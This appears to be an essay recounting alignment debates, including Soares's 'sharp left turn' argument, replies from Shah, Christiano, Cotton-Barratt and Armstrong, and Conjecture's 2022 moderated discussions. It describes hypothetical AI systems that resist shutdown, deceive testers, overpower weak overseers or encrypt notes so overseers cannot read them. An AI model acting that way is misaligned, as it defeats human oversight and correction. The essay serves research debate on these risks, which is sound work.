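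lc judged that Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had predicted that AI would learn skills on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine them to take on big technical projects, at first in collaboration with many people. lc thought this described very well how companies were training and using AI in 2026. Yudkowsky had thought sharp gains in ability were likely, but lc saw only steady ones, even though AI already did a lot of the work in AI research. lc also complained that Yudkowsky's argument relies mostly on phrases like "sufficiently powerful", so nobody can say which AI system would prove him wrong.

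Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" holds that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. In response, lc cited Yudkowsky's own later book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as evidence that governments could. A commenter replied that the original point was only that an agreement among powerful countries would delay AGI, because smaller groups would eventually be able to build it.

Other commenters questioned lc's praise of Christiano's forecasts. One pointed out that Christiano had lost the Olympiad bet and reported a recent conversation in which he put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40%. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The remaining 60% is higher than the roughly 50% chance of a hard takeoff he had said he would assign after a gold medal, although the two definitions may not match. If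 the report is accurate, he has moved some way towards Yudkowsky on the question behind many of their disagreements.

Another commenter argued that steady progress was weak evidence of safety. Danger might stay close to zero through many equal improvements, then rise steeply once an AI could pass its tests by deceiving its testers.

Someone also found a prediction of the kind that lc had wanted from Yudkowsky. In September 2022, Yudkowsky set up an interpretability question on the prediction market Manifold about whether, by the end of 2026, people will understand any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. Even this may not separate his view from Christiano's, because someone could also bet on "no" because they think the patterns inside language models are simple and familiar.

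The longest argument was about Yudkowsky's eighth point, where he reused his analogy of red and blue cars to argue that any AI able to do what people want will readily do things they don't want. lc thought this had turned out wrong in the way that mattered, because companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and those skills improved much faster than others. Companies could therefore train AI to catch other systems cheating, or to check whether a system had described its own actions accurately, without making it equally good at taking over the world.

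One critic replied that the best way to improve an AI at anything was still to improve it at everything. Specialised training could push one skill only a little ahead of the others, and the skills companies improved most were software development and AI research, which safety researchers would prefer to hold back. Alignment needs conceptual work, which is hard to train for because nobody can easily grade the answers.

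A third participant leaned towards lc's view, because the gains from this kind of training had spread to other tasks less than expected. But this participant also doubted that the training would produce good alignment researchers. Software is unusually easy to train for, because there are plenty of examples online and a computer can often check the answers.

Here the participants came close to the final step of double crux, which is to find something they could test. Ngo's crux about AI doing alignment research depends partly on how much of the improvement from training an AI on software carries over to its other abilities. lc was sure that the AI companies had measured this and hoped that someone from one of them would give a figure. The critic was happy to hear from them too, but warned that people at the companies usually say little about such things.

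## Researchers answer a charge of missing the hard problem, 2022

In the weeks after Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", Soares made a narrower charge. He described one problem, which he called the sharp left turn, then went through other researchers' plans by name and asked whether each would help solve it. Several of those researchers replied in the comments. Because they were all discussing the same problem, their disagreements with Soares are easier to identify than disagreements with Yudkowsky's 43 points.

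### The sharp left turn, step by step

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argued that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. His argument has four steps:

1. A developer trains an AI that becomes good at things far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It becomes good enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone.
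2. It needs no special training for its most impressive feats. Humans reached the moon without evolution first spending generations weeding out the worst rocket engineers.
3. The good behaviour that developers trained into the AI does not carry over in the same way.
4. The new abilities then work against that training, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody shuts the AI down.

His main evidence for the third step is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans understand genetics and could plan their lives around passing on genes, but they invented condoms instead.

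Soares explained the difference with what he called an attractor well. He argued that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and he compared the simple structure behind those lessons to the laws of arithmetic. Enough training will therefore tend to lead AIs to similar ways of thinking. But an AI that thinks this way could have almost any goal, and no similar attractor pulls it towards the goals its developers chose.

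He illustrated this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to avoid stripping Minecraft of its resources. The AI answers moral questions as well as any others, so OpenMind decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities start to generalise. The training that stopped it from convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely still works, because avoiding that error is part of thinking well, but the training that made it accept being shut down no longer does.

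None of this requires an AI that rewrites itself. As Soares pointed out, humans can't redesign their own brains, but they have easily outstripped the other animals.

He called the problem a normal scientific one, made trickier because people will probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent much time working with it. He did not think the problem was extraordinarily hard, and he was pessimistic mainly because almost nobody seemed to be working on it.

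### Soares goes through the plans

On 12 July, Soares (2022) tried to support that last claim in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Most of the post is imagined dialogues in which a researcher explains a plan and Soares says what is wrong with it. He judged each plan by whether it would solve the sharp left turn if it succeeded on its own terms, so he could give credit to a plan he expected to fail.

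One plan was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was plotting against them. Soares compared this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple arrangement of carbon atoms, but nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI aimed even at that. Truth is a harder target because people would first have to decide, for example, which ways of translating an AI's alien concepts count as manipulation. He concluded that the plan assumed a solution to the hard problem and then added further difficulties.

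Soares said something similar about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the main project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. In ELK, developers would train one AI system to report what another knows, including whether it is considering deception. Soares imagined someone scanning the brains of mammals as they evolved. This person might learn to read the visual cortex very well, then find those tools of little use once humans started to think about topology.

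He also doubted that an AI's most important gains would come from gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers during training. Much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. If an AI also learns most of its skills outside training, corrections made during training will miss those skills. He gave the same answer to the researcher Vivek Hebbar, who had suggested that each training step could make a system slightly better behaved as well as slightly more capable.

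Eric Drexler instead proposed avoiding the problem by splitting AI into separate services that would not pursue goals of their own. Soares was glad that some people were trying this, but he expected the services either to be too weak to matter or to contain an AGI that posed the same problem in full.

By Soares's count, about nine of roughly fifteen approaches assumed the hard problem away or hoped to avoid it, two might add a little safety if somebody else solved it, and four tackled it. Those four were three lines of work that MIRI supported and Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which Soares thought hardly anyone was pursuing. He was willing to add interpretability if its researchers aimed to understand an AGI well enough to reshape it.

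He expected all four to fail, but said he would start to think the odds were good if 200 people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent plans of this kind. For example, if each plan had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 8% with four plans and 87% with a hundred.

Soares was therefore making two of the four complaints that people call a streetlight charge. He thought most of the research would not reduce this threat, and that too few people were doing research that might. He mostly took the threat's importance for granted, since he had argued for it a month earlier.

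He called everyone whose plan he discussed highly commendable, and rejected the idea that people who try and fail are more to blame than people who never try. He also admitted that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans, and that he had shown only a few of the dialogues to the people in them, because asking for feedback had delayed the post.

One reader of *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* later wrote that they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of quotations. Another thought that checking every paraphrase would have taken too much work, and that people could correct mistakes in the comments.

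Some researchers corrected the post's account of their work. Wentworth wrote that he had never spent much time on what it called his main project. A member of the ELK team objected that the team did not expect to detect deception by asking an AI, since the AI might not know that it was being deceptive. The post was still useful despite its inaccuracies, because the people it described knew their own plans and could say exactly what was wrong. But someone who read it without the comments would have misunderstood several of the plans.

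### Shah doubts that the turn will happen

Soares had written one dialogue with a character who is a deliberately crude mixture of Shah and Ngo. When asked for a plan, the character proposes to train the AI, watch for bad goals, and hope for the best. Soares objects that this doesn't begin to deal with the problem of the AI's abilities falling into an attractor while its alignment does not.

Shah agreed that the plans he considered did not engage much with scenarios like a sharp left turn. He wrote that this was because he didn't expect one to happen and was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he did expect. He clarified that he was calling a sharp left turn unlikely, not saying that it would be hopeless and that people should therefore ignore it.

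He then guessed at the beliefs behind Soares's view:

- Capabilities have roughly one natural structure, and nearly any AGI will have it unless its builders have a deep mastery of intelligence.
- At some point, a system will therefore change from a soup in which everything is mixed together to one with clean capabilities and muddled alignment.

Shah named the first of these as the main point of disagreement. He said that if he was wrong about it, and had understood the sharp left turn correctly, his own methods would not help much against it unless something like interpretability succeeded so wildly that people mastered intelligence.

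He said he would no longer agree that his plan missed the problem if capabilities could have many structures, even if the usual one was a system that relentlessly maximises some dangerous goal. In that case, closer oversight during training might produce a different structure. He described his plan as making the people and tools that oversee an AI as good as possible at noticing problems in its behaviour and reasoning.

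In a few paragraphs, Shah turned the charge that his work would not help into a disagreement about where the danger lay. His reply also shows that the claim about structure was a crux for him, at least on whether his research addressed the danger. Soares clearly believed something close to that claim, but we can't tell from Shah's guess whether Soares would have changed his opinion of the field if he had stopped believing it.

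Shah gave no probability beyond "unlikely". Ngo, answering the same dialogue, put roughly 20% on Soares's view. An event with a 20% probability can still account for most of the risk, so that figure alone doesn't justify working on other things. Suppose a sharp left turn has a 20% chance of happening, and catastrophe has a 90% chance if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The turn then contributes 18 percentage points of risk and everything else contributes 8, so the turn makes up 69% of the total. With those invented figures for catastrophe, the turn would make up less than half of the risk only if its probability were below 10%.

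Ngo seems to have partly sympathised with this view. He wanted more people to aim their work directly at worlds where the problem is hard, but he thought good ideas could still come from unexpected directions. He recognised that this must be frustrating for Soares, who could hardly refute ideas nobody had thought of yet.

Soares had suggested a way to test this. Each side could list the training methods it thought would help. He would then go through the other side's list and either explain why each method would fail or find one that surprised him and change his mind. He put the exercise off to avoid delaying the post, and no such exchange seems to have appeared.

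### Cotton-Barratt: avoiding the problem and missing it

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the paper on truthful AI, liked both of Soares's posts and agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems. But he said his group had never meant truthful AI as a solution to the hard part of alignment. A co-author who had written most of the paper's alignment appendix made the same point, and added that making AI truthful would run into many of the same difficulties as aligning it, which was almost the same observation Soares had made as a criticism.

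Cotton-Barratt had other reasons for the project. Institutions that kept AI truthful might help society handle hard problems later, including alignment. Work on truthfulness might also attract talented people who would otherwise not think about alignment, and what they learned might help solve it.

He therefore accepted that Soares could blame him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but rejected "the charge of missing the point". He had made that choice because he couldn't see the hard part clearly and feared that a direct attempt would produce work he would later consider irrelevant. He also saw useful things to do elsewhere, and thought ignoring them would be a real loss.

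Cotton-Barratt compared his approach to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who likened a hard problem to a nut that one could soak until it opened instead of hammering it. Cotton-Barratt planned to work on various related things and return to the central problem now and then to see whether it looked clearer. He admitted that he might never solve it.

This reply is mainly about the complaint that a researcher is avoiding a hard problem. Cotton-Barratt was avoiding it on purpose because he thought he would achieve more that way. He had explained his reasons so that Soares would know what he needed "to be moved on". Soares could have tried to show him a part of the problem clear enough to work on, or argued that his indirect projects would achieve little. Arguing that the sharp left turn was likely would probably have had less effect, since Cotton-Barratt already suspected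 something like it.

He also wanted to know exactly what would count as a sharp left turn and whether one would happen. Christiano thought this was the main thing missing from Soares's argument.

### Christiano asks for concrete cases

Christiano, who had published his list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky the month before, replied at length about ELK. He thought Soares was relying on a rough intuition about which part of alignment was hard, and that neither experiments nor formal reasoning had yet had much chance to test it. After years of contact with MIRI, he suspected he understood its position better than almost anyone else outside the organization, but he still couldn't tell what the supposed problem was.

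His own method was to describe a specific way an AI might think, check whether a proposed solution would still work, and add any failure to a list of problems. He tried this with Soares's suggestion that abilities might come from somewhere other than gradient descent. He could think of four main sources:

- The AI might search for good plans or hypotheses internally.
- Patterns of thought inside the AI might compete, with the most powerful spreading.
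- The AI might work out how to think better.
- The AI might start using new algorithms that bring dangers of their own.

He thought some of these were real problems, but none would defeat his approach. For example, if developers have succeeded at alignment so far, an AI that discovers a risky new way of thinking will also want to make it safe. Developers could prepare the AI well for new alignment problems, as they would prepare future humans who might face them.

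Christiano answered the comparison with brain scans in a similar way. Soares had pictured applying a finished tool to a mind that had suddenly become alien. Christiano's team assumed they had a good reporting system before one small step of training, and asked how to get a good one after it. If they could always do this, the reporter would stay good however strange the AI became. This works like a proof by induction, so Soares needed to describe a step at which it would fail, or a large gain that did not come in such steps.

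A reader offered a case of that second kind, in which a language model's weights stay fixed but the model can write notes to itself, test ideas and record the results. The reader compared it to an immortal scientist with a poor memory, trapped in an escape room, who writes down every trick and encrypts the notes so that the room's owner can't read them. The model and its notes together could become much more capable without further training, while the reporter, which nobody had updated, fell behind. The reader didn't claim that this was especially probable, but it was the sort of example Christiano had asked for.

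Christiano was therefore disputing whether ELK would fail, and he hardly discussed how much of the total risk came from a sharp left turn. Soares had given him analogies, but Christiano said he would change his mind about the plan if someone gave a specific case in which it failed, or a precise argument that the cases nobody could describe were much worse than the ones people could.

### Concrete problems or concrete solutions?

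Wentworth thought Christiano's method left out something important. In a summary he himself called uncharitable, he said Christiano was assuming that stating the problem concretely was not the hard part. Researchers often notice the same obstacle in one plan after another before they can define it. Wentworth argued that if they may work only on obstacles they can already define, they will waste time on plans that are very likely hopeless.

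Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant only that people could describe examples and say where a particular plan would fail, not that the description had to be formal. He would take a vague obstacle seriously if it summed up many observed failures, but he didn't think the sharp left turn did. He said existing plans failed for simpler reasons, and nobody had found a plan that avoided those problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

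Wentworth had also objected that the method would produce plans that ignore unknown dangers, the opposite of how people who work on security ought to think. Christiano replied with a comparison that he admitted was unfair to Wentworth's view. He imagined a sceptic telling a cryptographer who is trying to stop a known attack that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it. This was one of the few visible changes of mind in the discussion, but it concerned how to do research and did not settle whether a sharp left turn was likely.

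Another commenter then suggested that each camp was complaining that the other was not concrete enough, with Christiano wanting concrete problems from Soares and Yudkowsky, who in turn wanted concrete solutions from Christiano and others.

Christiano rejected this diagnosis. His team was writing down algorithms meant to solve ELK and then looking for examples that broke them, so it was working on solutions and problems together. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about both. He thought they would say that he was precise about the parts that didn't matter and had pushed all the difficulty into the parts he left vague. He suggested that the real disagreement was about what kind of concreteness was possible or desirable, and the commenter agreed.

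Christiano's version explains more, because Soares was judging whether Christiano's algorithms addressed a problem that Soares thought he could see. Another page of algorithms might have satisfied Soares if he had only wanted a more detailed solution, but it would not have shown Christiano that problem. Christiano did accept one of the commenter's suggestions, that how well people understood the problem was a big crux.

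### Armstrong and Soares don't settle what the plan is

One part of Soares's post quoted real messages from Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. Soares had not been able to work out Armstrong's views from his published writing, so he showed the two of them a draft, and they asked him to quote them.

Their idea, concept extrapolation, starts from the fact that several rules can fit the same training examples. An AI trained to spot collapsed lungs in X-rays may learn to look for the drains that doctors insert afterwards, because drains are easier to see. Armstrong wanted an AI to notice when a change in its picture of the world made the two rules give different answers, and to update its goal at the same moment. Greater capability would then directly improve the AI's alignment, or at least change it.

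The team had built a small test with pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had a matching word written on it, so the label could refer to the face or the word. Other pictures had mismatches, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. A good algorithm would identify both possible meanings of the label and retain both.

Gorman and Armstrong agreed with Soares about more of the threat than Shah did. Gorman called Soares's post on the sharp left turn excellent and accepted that capabilities form an attractor well. But Soares could not see how work on image classifiers would help with an AGI, and asked several times. He eventually summed up their answers as wanting alignment to generalise when capabilities do, and hoping that image classifiers would query people about ambiguous pictures. He thought such queries were worth trying but had little to do with the main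 problem.

Armstrong apologised in the comments for having "again failed to communicate" the idea. He wrote that asking people was a minor part of the method, and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. The main task was to make the AI generate several ways of extending its goal to new situations, including at least one that humans would survive. Choosing among them came afterwards. Soares does not seem to have replied, so the exchange ended without agreement on what the proposal was.

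Neither Soares nor Armstrong managed to describe the other's view in words that the other accepted, even though Armstrong was quoted accurately. Until one of them did, they couldn't estimate how much of the threat the work might remove. Shah had found a clear disagreement using only a crude invented dialogue, because he could restate Soares's position as well as his own.

### The replies against the four steps

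| | Main complaint in dispute | Both name the threat | Each gives a weight | A claim that would move both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Wrong threat | Yes | Only "unlikely" from Shah | Named by Shah, unconfirmed by Soares |
| Cotton-Barratt | Avoiding the hard problem | In outline | No | Only his own reasons |
| Christiano | Work would not help | No, he asks for cases | No | Only what would move him |
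| Armstrong | Work would not help | Mostly | No | None |

Shah got furthest, since he needed only a response from Soares to complete the third step. The researchers objected least to the complaint that too few people were working on the problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ngo both accepted much of it, though neither offered to switch to that work.

None of the four announced a change of work as a result. Soares wrote that MIRI already funded, or had offered to fund, nearly everyone he knew of doing new work that might solve the problem, so its funding could not change much either. The post was more likely to influence newcomers and other funders. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy published a list of technical safety research it wanted to fund. The list links to the post, but that doesn't show that the argument affected which projects got money.

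### What became of Shah's claim

Soares seems never to have answered Shah's comment. A reader of Soares's June post had already asked him a related question. The reader suggested that even if thinking accurately and pursuing goals coherently share a deep structure, AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursues goals coherently. The reader compared this to matter and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level, though people who learn to produce huge amounts of energy still can't turn it into useful amounts of matter.

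In August 2022, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues) tried to make the argument more precise by dividing it into claims that people could accept or reject separately. The claims were that capabilities generalise to many domains, perhaps all at once and in a sudden jump, that alignment techniques that used to work then stop working, and that humans fail to intervene. Krakovna later wrote that the DeepMind team's own threat model required wide generalisation, human failure to intervene and a weaker form of the claim about alignment techniques, but not a sudden jump. Someone who rejects the sharp left turn can therefore still expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe.

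Shah's claim about a single structure is not on that list, though it would support some of the claims that are. A sympathetic reviewer, in *Sharp Left Turn*, thought that people at MIRI had a more specific account of how general capabilities arise, and that Soares's June post might not have conveyed it. If so, Shah had good reason to find the argument hard to follow.

Quintin Pope disputed the evidence from evolution. He argued that humans pulled ahead of other animals by removing an enormous inefficiency that could be removed only once. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture lets each generation build on what the last one learned. He thought AI training had no similarly large inefficiency that would be easy to remove, so human history is little evidence about whether AI will improve suddenly.

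In the comments on Soares's July post, Pope had also questioned the comparison between genes and goals. Evolution shaped the human brain's learning process and its rewards, and people then acquire their values by learning. He thought this learning was a much better guide to AI, and gave it about 66% of the weight when estimating how goals relate to training, against 4% for evolution. He argued that a person who grows up loving dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out after becoming much more powerful. Another commenter objected that this was true only because evolution had already given humans a capacity for compassion, which AI developers would still have to find a way to reproduce.

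In 2025, Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He set out the case for a sharp left turn and the opposite case that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He traced part of the conflict to different assumptions about how much an AI works on its own and how much people supervise it. He ended up mostly pessimistic. His explanation suggests a more practical crux than Shah's, because developers decide how closely to supervise their systems.

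The steady gains that lc reported in 2026 are some evidence for Shah's expectations about suddenness over Soares's, at least up to the level that the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 had reached.

Soares warned in June 2022 that he expected little further evidence before the sharp left turn itself. AI that answered moral questions just as well as other questions would not reassure him. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He did not say which thresholds, but hoped to recognize them. Nobody else can therefore tell whether the systems of 2026 have passed one.

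Newer systems make his case of the scientist in the escape room less hypothetical. A later reader of the argument pointed out that language models can now save knowledge, strategies and code for later use, so they can learn without gradient descent. This doesn't show that such learning would undo a system's alignment.

None of this tests Shah's claim directly. To test it, researchers would need to check whether AI systems built in different ways become more alike as they grow more capable, in how they pursue goals as well as in what they know.

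## Moderated discussions between organisations, 2022

Shah's comment to Soares went unanswered. A question is harder to ignore when two people have set aside two hours to talk and a moderator can remind them of it. Conjecture, an alignment start-up that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched in London in 2022, organised conversations of this kind at the end of that year.

### The format

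Conjecture modelled its 2022 discussions on MIRI's 2021 chat logs. In the series index, *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, Miotti (2023) described the goal as bringing out positions and disagreements, identifying cruxes, and publishing the debates whenever possible. Conjecture thought publishing would help keep people honest, because a belief stated in public is a small commitment that others can hold them to. It also expected commenters to catch mistakes, and later debates to start from better arguments.

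The participants first agreed on topics in a short exchange. The default topic was "How hard is alignment?", because Conjecture had found that it disagreed with most people about this. They then wrote to each other for about two hours in a private Slack channel. When Conjecture could find a moderator, the moderator helped them look for cruxes, kept the conversation moving and summarised their disagreements.

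Afterwards, participants could clarify their remarks, remove anything they thought dangerous or bad for their organisation's image, or veto publication. Conjecture added the veto for people at AI companies, who expected their managers and communications staff to examine anything they said in public.

### Two forecasts of spending

Christiano and Alfour talked on 11 December 2022, with Andrea Miotti moderating lightly. Alfour chose two topics from a list Christiano had emailed: whether particular safety techniques would work, and how AI companies would behave. Most of Alfour's pessimism came from these two topics. He thought that companies were in a race to the bottom, that alignment was hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and that the race left people little time to improve.

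Christiano asked whether a race to the bottom meant that companies would spend too little on alignment or that they would refuse to slow down when they needed to. He expected 5–50% of total investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He also thought concern about AI would cause some delay, perhaps three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his median bad scenario.

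Alfour expected only 1–5%, but his main worry was that the money would not reach useful work, because funders find it very hard to tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano didn't see what this had to do with a race, since companies could spend 30% of their resources on alignment and still achieve little. Alfour added that it was hard to separate spending on alignment from spending on public relations.

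Christiano then worked out why their figures differed. He predicted that Alfour would say "that's not real alignment" about each investment, which would keep the total low, and that their real disagreement would be about what progress on alignment looks like. Alfour said that he had been trying to make this point, and that spending was therefore a poor measure.

The two forecasts may have been compatible. If companies spent 20% of their money on what they called alignment, and Alfour counted a tenth of that as real alignment work, he would put the figure at 2%. His low forecast was based on a streetlight charge, and the two men could have argued about company budgets without noticing it.

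Christiano suggested they instead discuss something he considered helpful but Alfour might not, such as using AI assistants to help people supervise other AI systems.

### Could the supervisor keep up?

In its simplest form, the plan has four steps:

1. Developers take a random sample of an AI's decisions and evaluate them.
2. AI assistants help with the evaluation.
3. The evaluation is good enough that any action the AI knows people would dislike on reflection can be expected to get a low reward.
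4. Training therefore favours an AI that tries to act well.

Christiano saw two main ways for this to fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the AI might behave well during training and then pursue some other goal later.

In Alfour's thought experiment, a supervisor can judge plans that reach up to a day ahead, and the AI planner has learned to avoid bad plans on that scale. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead. It recommends a harmful long-term plan, and the people and their supervisor approve it because they can't see what is wrong with it.

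In Christiano's view, the thought experiment skipped the important step, where the planner gains its new ability. Whatever taught the planner to look further ahead might also teach the supervisor to do so. In his version, the two were parts of a single network and learned from the same data. Training rewarded the planner for proposing plans that people, with the supervisor's help, judged to be good, and the supervisor for accurately answering questions about what a plan would do.

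Alfour tried to fill in the missing step with an example. A model might look up teaching techniques on the internet and try ten, with only the last one working. Christiano replied that the supervisor would learn from the same ten trials, so the example didn't explain why only the planner would improve.

Christiano had met a similar difficulty earlier, when Alfour worried about "phase shifts" in which an AI starts to represent its knowledge in a new way and so defeats interpretability tools. Christiano asked how often Alfour expected this to happen. If it happened often, people could study it in advance, and if it happened only once, Alfour needed to say why and when. In one of Alfour's examples, developers find a network's pattern for a forbidden concept and train the network not to use it, but the network then stores the concept another way. Christiano thought researchers could test for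 this as soon as they had the tools, and he expected that existing models could already make such a switch.

### A threat from outside the model

The participants spent much of the session establishing what Christiano's plan was. For example, Alfour asked what would happen if the planner proposed using a calculator. Christiano explained that the supervisor could give the proposal a low reward if it looked risky, and that if the planner went ahead, both would see the result.

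Once Alfour understood this, he could explain his worry that the planner would rely more and more on things outside itself, such as tools, stored notes and other programs. Eventually a larger system, with the original model as only one part, would make the predictions and take the actions. The model's own beliefs and goals would then matter less. The larger system could become dangerous even if the model inside it was aligned, and the model might not detect the change.

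Alfour hadn't included this in his opening reasons for pessimism, though he had hinted at it when he mentioned information stored outside a network. It resembles a case that a reader had raised with Christiano in July, about a language model that writes notes. Neither Christiano nor Alfour was sure whether this was also what Soares and Yudkowsky meant by a sharp left turn.

Christiano first considered a simpler case, in which the AI builds a successor to take over its job. He hoped an aligned AI would try to align its successor, just as people were trying to align the AI. If Alfour's only objection was that the second system would be hard to align, he was putting off the explanation, because someone could say the same about a third system and a fourth without ever explaining what made any of them hard to align.

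Alfour replied that something like this had already happened to humans. With language, writing, calculators and computers, people had come to do much less to spread their genes. Christiano answered that humans had never cared about spreading their genes. He imagined people before the invention of writing who worried that it might change what humans valued. He thought they should have tried to leave their descendants in a good position but not worried much about solving the problem themselves, because their descendants would have a long time to deal with it.

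Alfour pointed out that AI systems learn and interact with the world much faster than people do, so the change could come very quickly. Christiano replied that the systems would also work faster on preventing such changes, so Alfour would have to show that they would change in ways they were trying to avoid without getting similarly better at preventing it. Alfour agreed and called this a crux he wanted to explore, but they had only half an hour left.

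Christiano broadly conceded that three standard techniques would not help with this threat: training on human feedback, training on examples designed to make a model fail, and interpretability. He also accepted that, in principle, a model with only pencil and paper could take part in disempowering everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". Interpretability tools would not find the plan in such a model because the model would not contain it.

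### What they left open

Neither man said how much of the total risk came from this threat. Christiano came closest when he said he might work on it if more pressing problems were already taken care of.

An example with invented figures illustrates how much the missing weights could matter. Suppose a technique removes 2% of the risk from models with bad goals of their own and none of the risk from larger systems. Someone who attributes 80% of the total risk to those models and 20% to larger systems would expect the technique to remove 1.6% of the total. Someone who reverses those shares would expect it to remove 0.4%, even though both agree completely about how the technique affects each source of risk.

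But Christiano probably wouldn't accept the zero without qualification, because on his view the same technique would help indirectly with the second threat. He thought that by the time the problem of larger systems became severe, AI would be much better than people at reasoning about it. The main thing for people to do was therefore to align the first generation of models, and aligning whatever came next was "the job for the ML we build". Whether aligned models could control how their tools changed them is a good candidate for a double crux. If Alfour came to believe they could, he would have less reason to dismiss Christiano's kind of research, and if Christiano came to believe they couldn't, he would have a reason to work on something else. However, neither of them said what he would do differently.

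They spent the last 20 minutes on whether companies would respond to warnings. Christiano expected researchers to build small test cases in which an AI behaves well until it can overpower a deliberately weak overseer, then does so on its first attempt. He thought these cases, together with tests suggesting that a real AI coup was possible, would persuade the leading companies to slow down. Alfour expected people to say that a laboratory result didn't count, and that the system they were already using was safe.

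Christiano had also asked whether Alfour's doubts about learning from experiments applied only to deceptive AI or also to AI that exploits flaws in its reward. Christiano was much more confident that researchers could study the second kind in advance. Alfour doesn't seem to have answered, even after Miotti repeated the question. At the end, Christiano suggested leaving the unresolved points because many depended on the main crux. Both wanted to return to that crux, but Miotti's index lists no second conversation between them.

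### Shah and Leahy

Shah, the researcher from DeepMind, talked to Leahy that same month. Their conversation was published on 1 May 2023 as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023). The moderator, Akash Wasil, took a more active part than Miotti had, and asked both men how likely it was that advanced AI would get out of control and disempower humanity. Leahy said 90%, adding that he would say 99% if he were more overconfident. Shah said it was less likely than not.

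This struck Wasil because the two had agreed on most of what they discussed. Both expected AI to get better at improving itself in a runaway loop. Shah said such agreement was common, and that he didn't disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about much either, apart from something like the nature of intelligence.

Shah thought a lot depended on how coherent an AI was, meaning how consistently it pursued its goals, when people could no longer check its decisions for themselves. If it was about as coherent as a human, people would have had a chance to shape its goals through close supervision, and it might then keep itself aligned as it grew more intelligent. Leahy thought people would lose the ability to check sooner. He said a system with GPT-4's computing power and data and a human's coherence might already be AGI, which would be too late.

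Shah and Leahy tried to estimate the time between AI as coherent as a human and AI that could take over the world. Shah expected at least a year. Leahy was less sure but accepted a year for the sake of argument, and asked what people would do in that year to make things go well. Shah described teams of people with better tools, who would notice whenever the system did something they didn't want and train it not to. Leahy objected that this amounted to saying people will solve alignment in worlds where they develop the tools to solve it.

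Shah asked why Leahy thought people couldn't already supervise AI. Leahy imagined a language model that sometimes writes "lilac" when it should write "violet". Developers could correct it with more training, but they wouldn't know whether it was right in cases they hadn't tested. Shah thought this was the wrong standard for current models. He preferred to ask whether developers could fix a model that behaved badly even though it had the knowledge to behave well. Leahy wanted to hear more, but they had run out of time.

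Leahy and Shah gave estimates of risk, which Christiano and Alfour did not do in their conversation, but the estimates were for catastrophe as a whole. Leahy's 90% and Shah's "less likely than not" do not show how either man would divide the risk. A reader of the transcript suggested a crux that might have served them better: whether the rough alignment that developers can already achieve will get easier as models come to understand people's wishes, or harder as models become aware of their own situation. The reader expected it to get harder, and said that expecting the opposite would bring the reader's own view much closer to Shah's.

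Conjecture also held a discussion with Wentworth, who was then working independently, and announced that it would publish it shortly. It seems never to have done so, as the discussion is missing from both Miotti's index and Conjecture's list of articles. It could have contrasted sharply with Leahy's, because Wentworth was publicly hopeful at the time. In January 2023 he appeared on the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, in *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), as someone who gave better than even odds of aligning AI within 10 to 15 years.

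### Who was missing

Conjecture invited independent researchers and people from seven organisations: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, MIRI and Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Four discussions took place, and two became public. Conjecture withheld the discussion with an OpenAI researcher because OpenAI afterwards strongly recommended that its employee not publish it.

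Conjecture first reported that most people it contacted had been very interested, but that many later said their organisations would not let them share their positions publicly. One reader was surprised that this applied to Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI, and asked for details. Conjecture then admitted that it had overgeneralised. People at those three organisations had not been interested at the time. Only the people at Anthropic had said that their employer was very strict about public statements and very wary of bad publicity.

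Shah also corrected the impression that DeepMind was holding up his transcript. He wrote that he hadn't yet sent it to anyone there for review, because Conjecture still had to clean it up. He expected some scrutiny but not much, and said it was mostly inaccurate to suggest that DeepMind had discouraged him from talking about AI risk. So the evidence that employers got in the way concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Both were building some of the most advanced AI in the world, and their staff's views were among the most useful to have.

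Another reader wanted a way to pressure the organisations that had refused, and suspected that nervous lawyers and HR departments were a likelier cause than any real risk of leaking technical ideas. Conjecture's reasons for publishing suggest another cause. If a public statement of belief works as a small commitment, a company has good reason to worry when its researchers make one.

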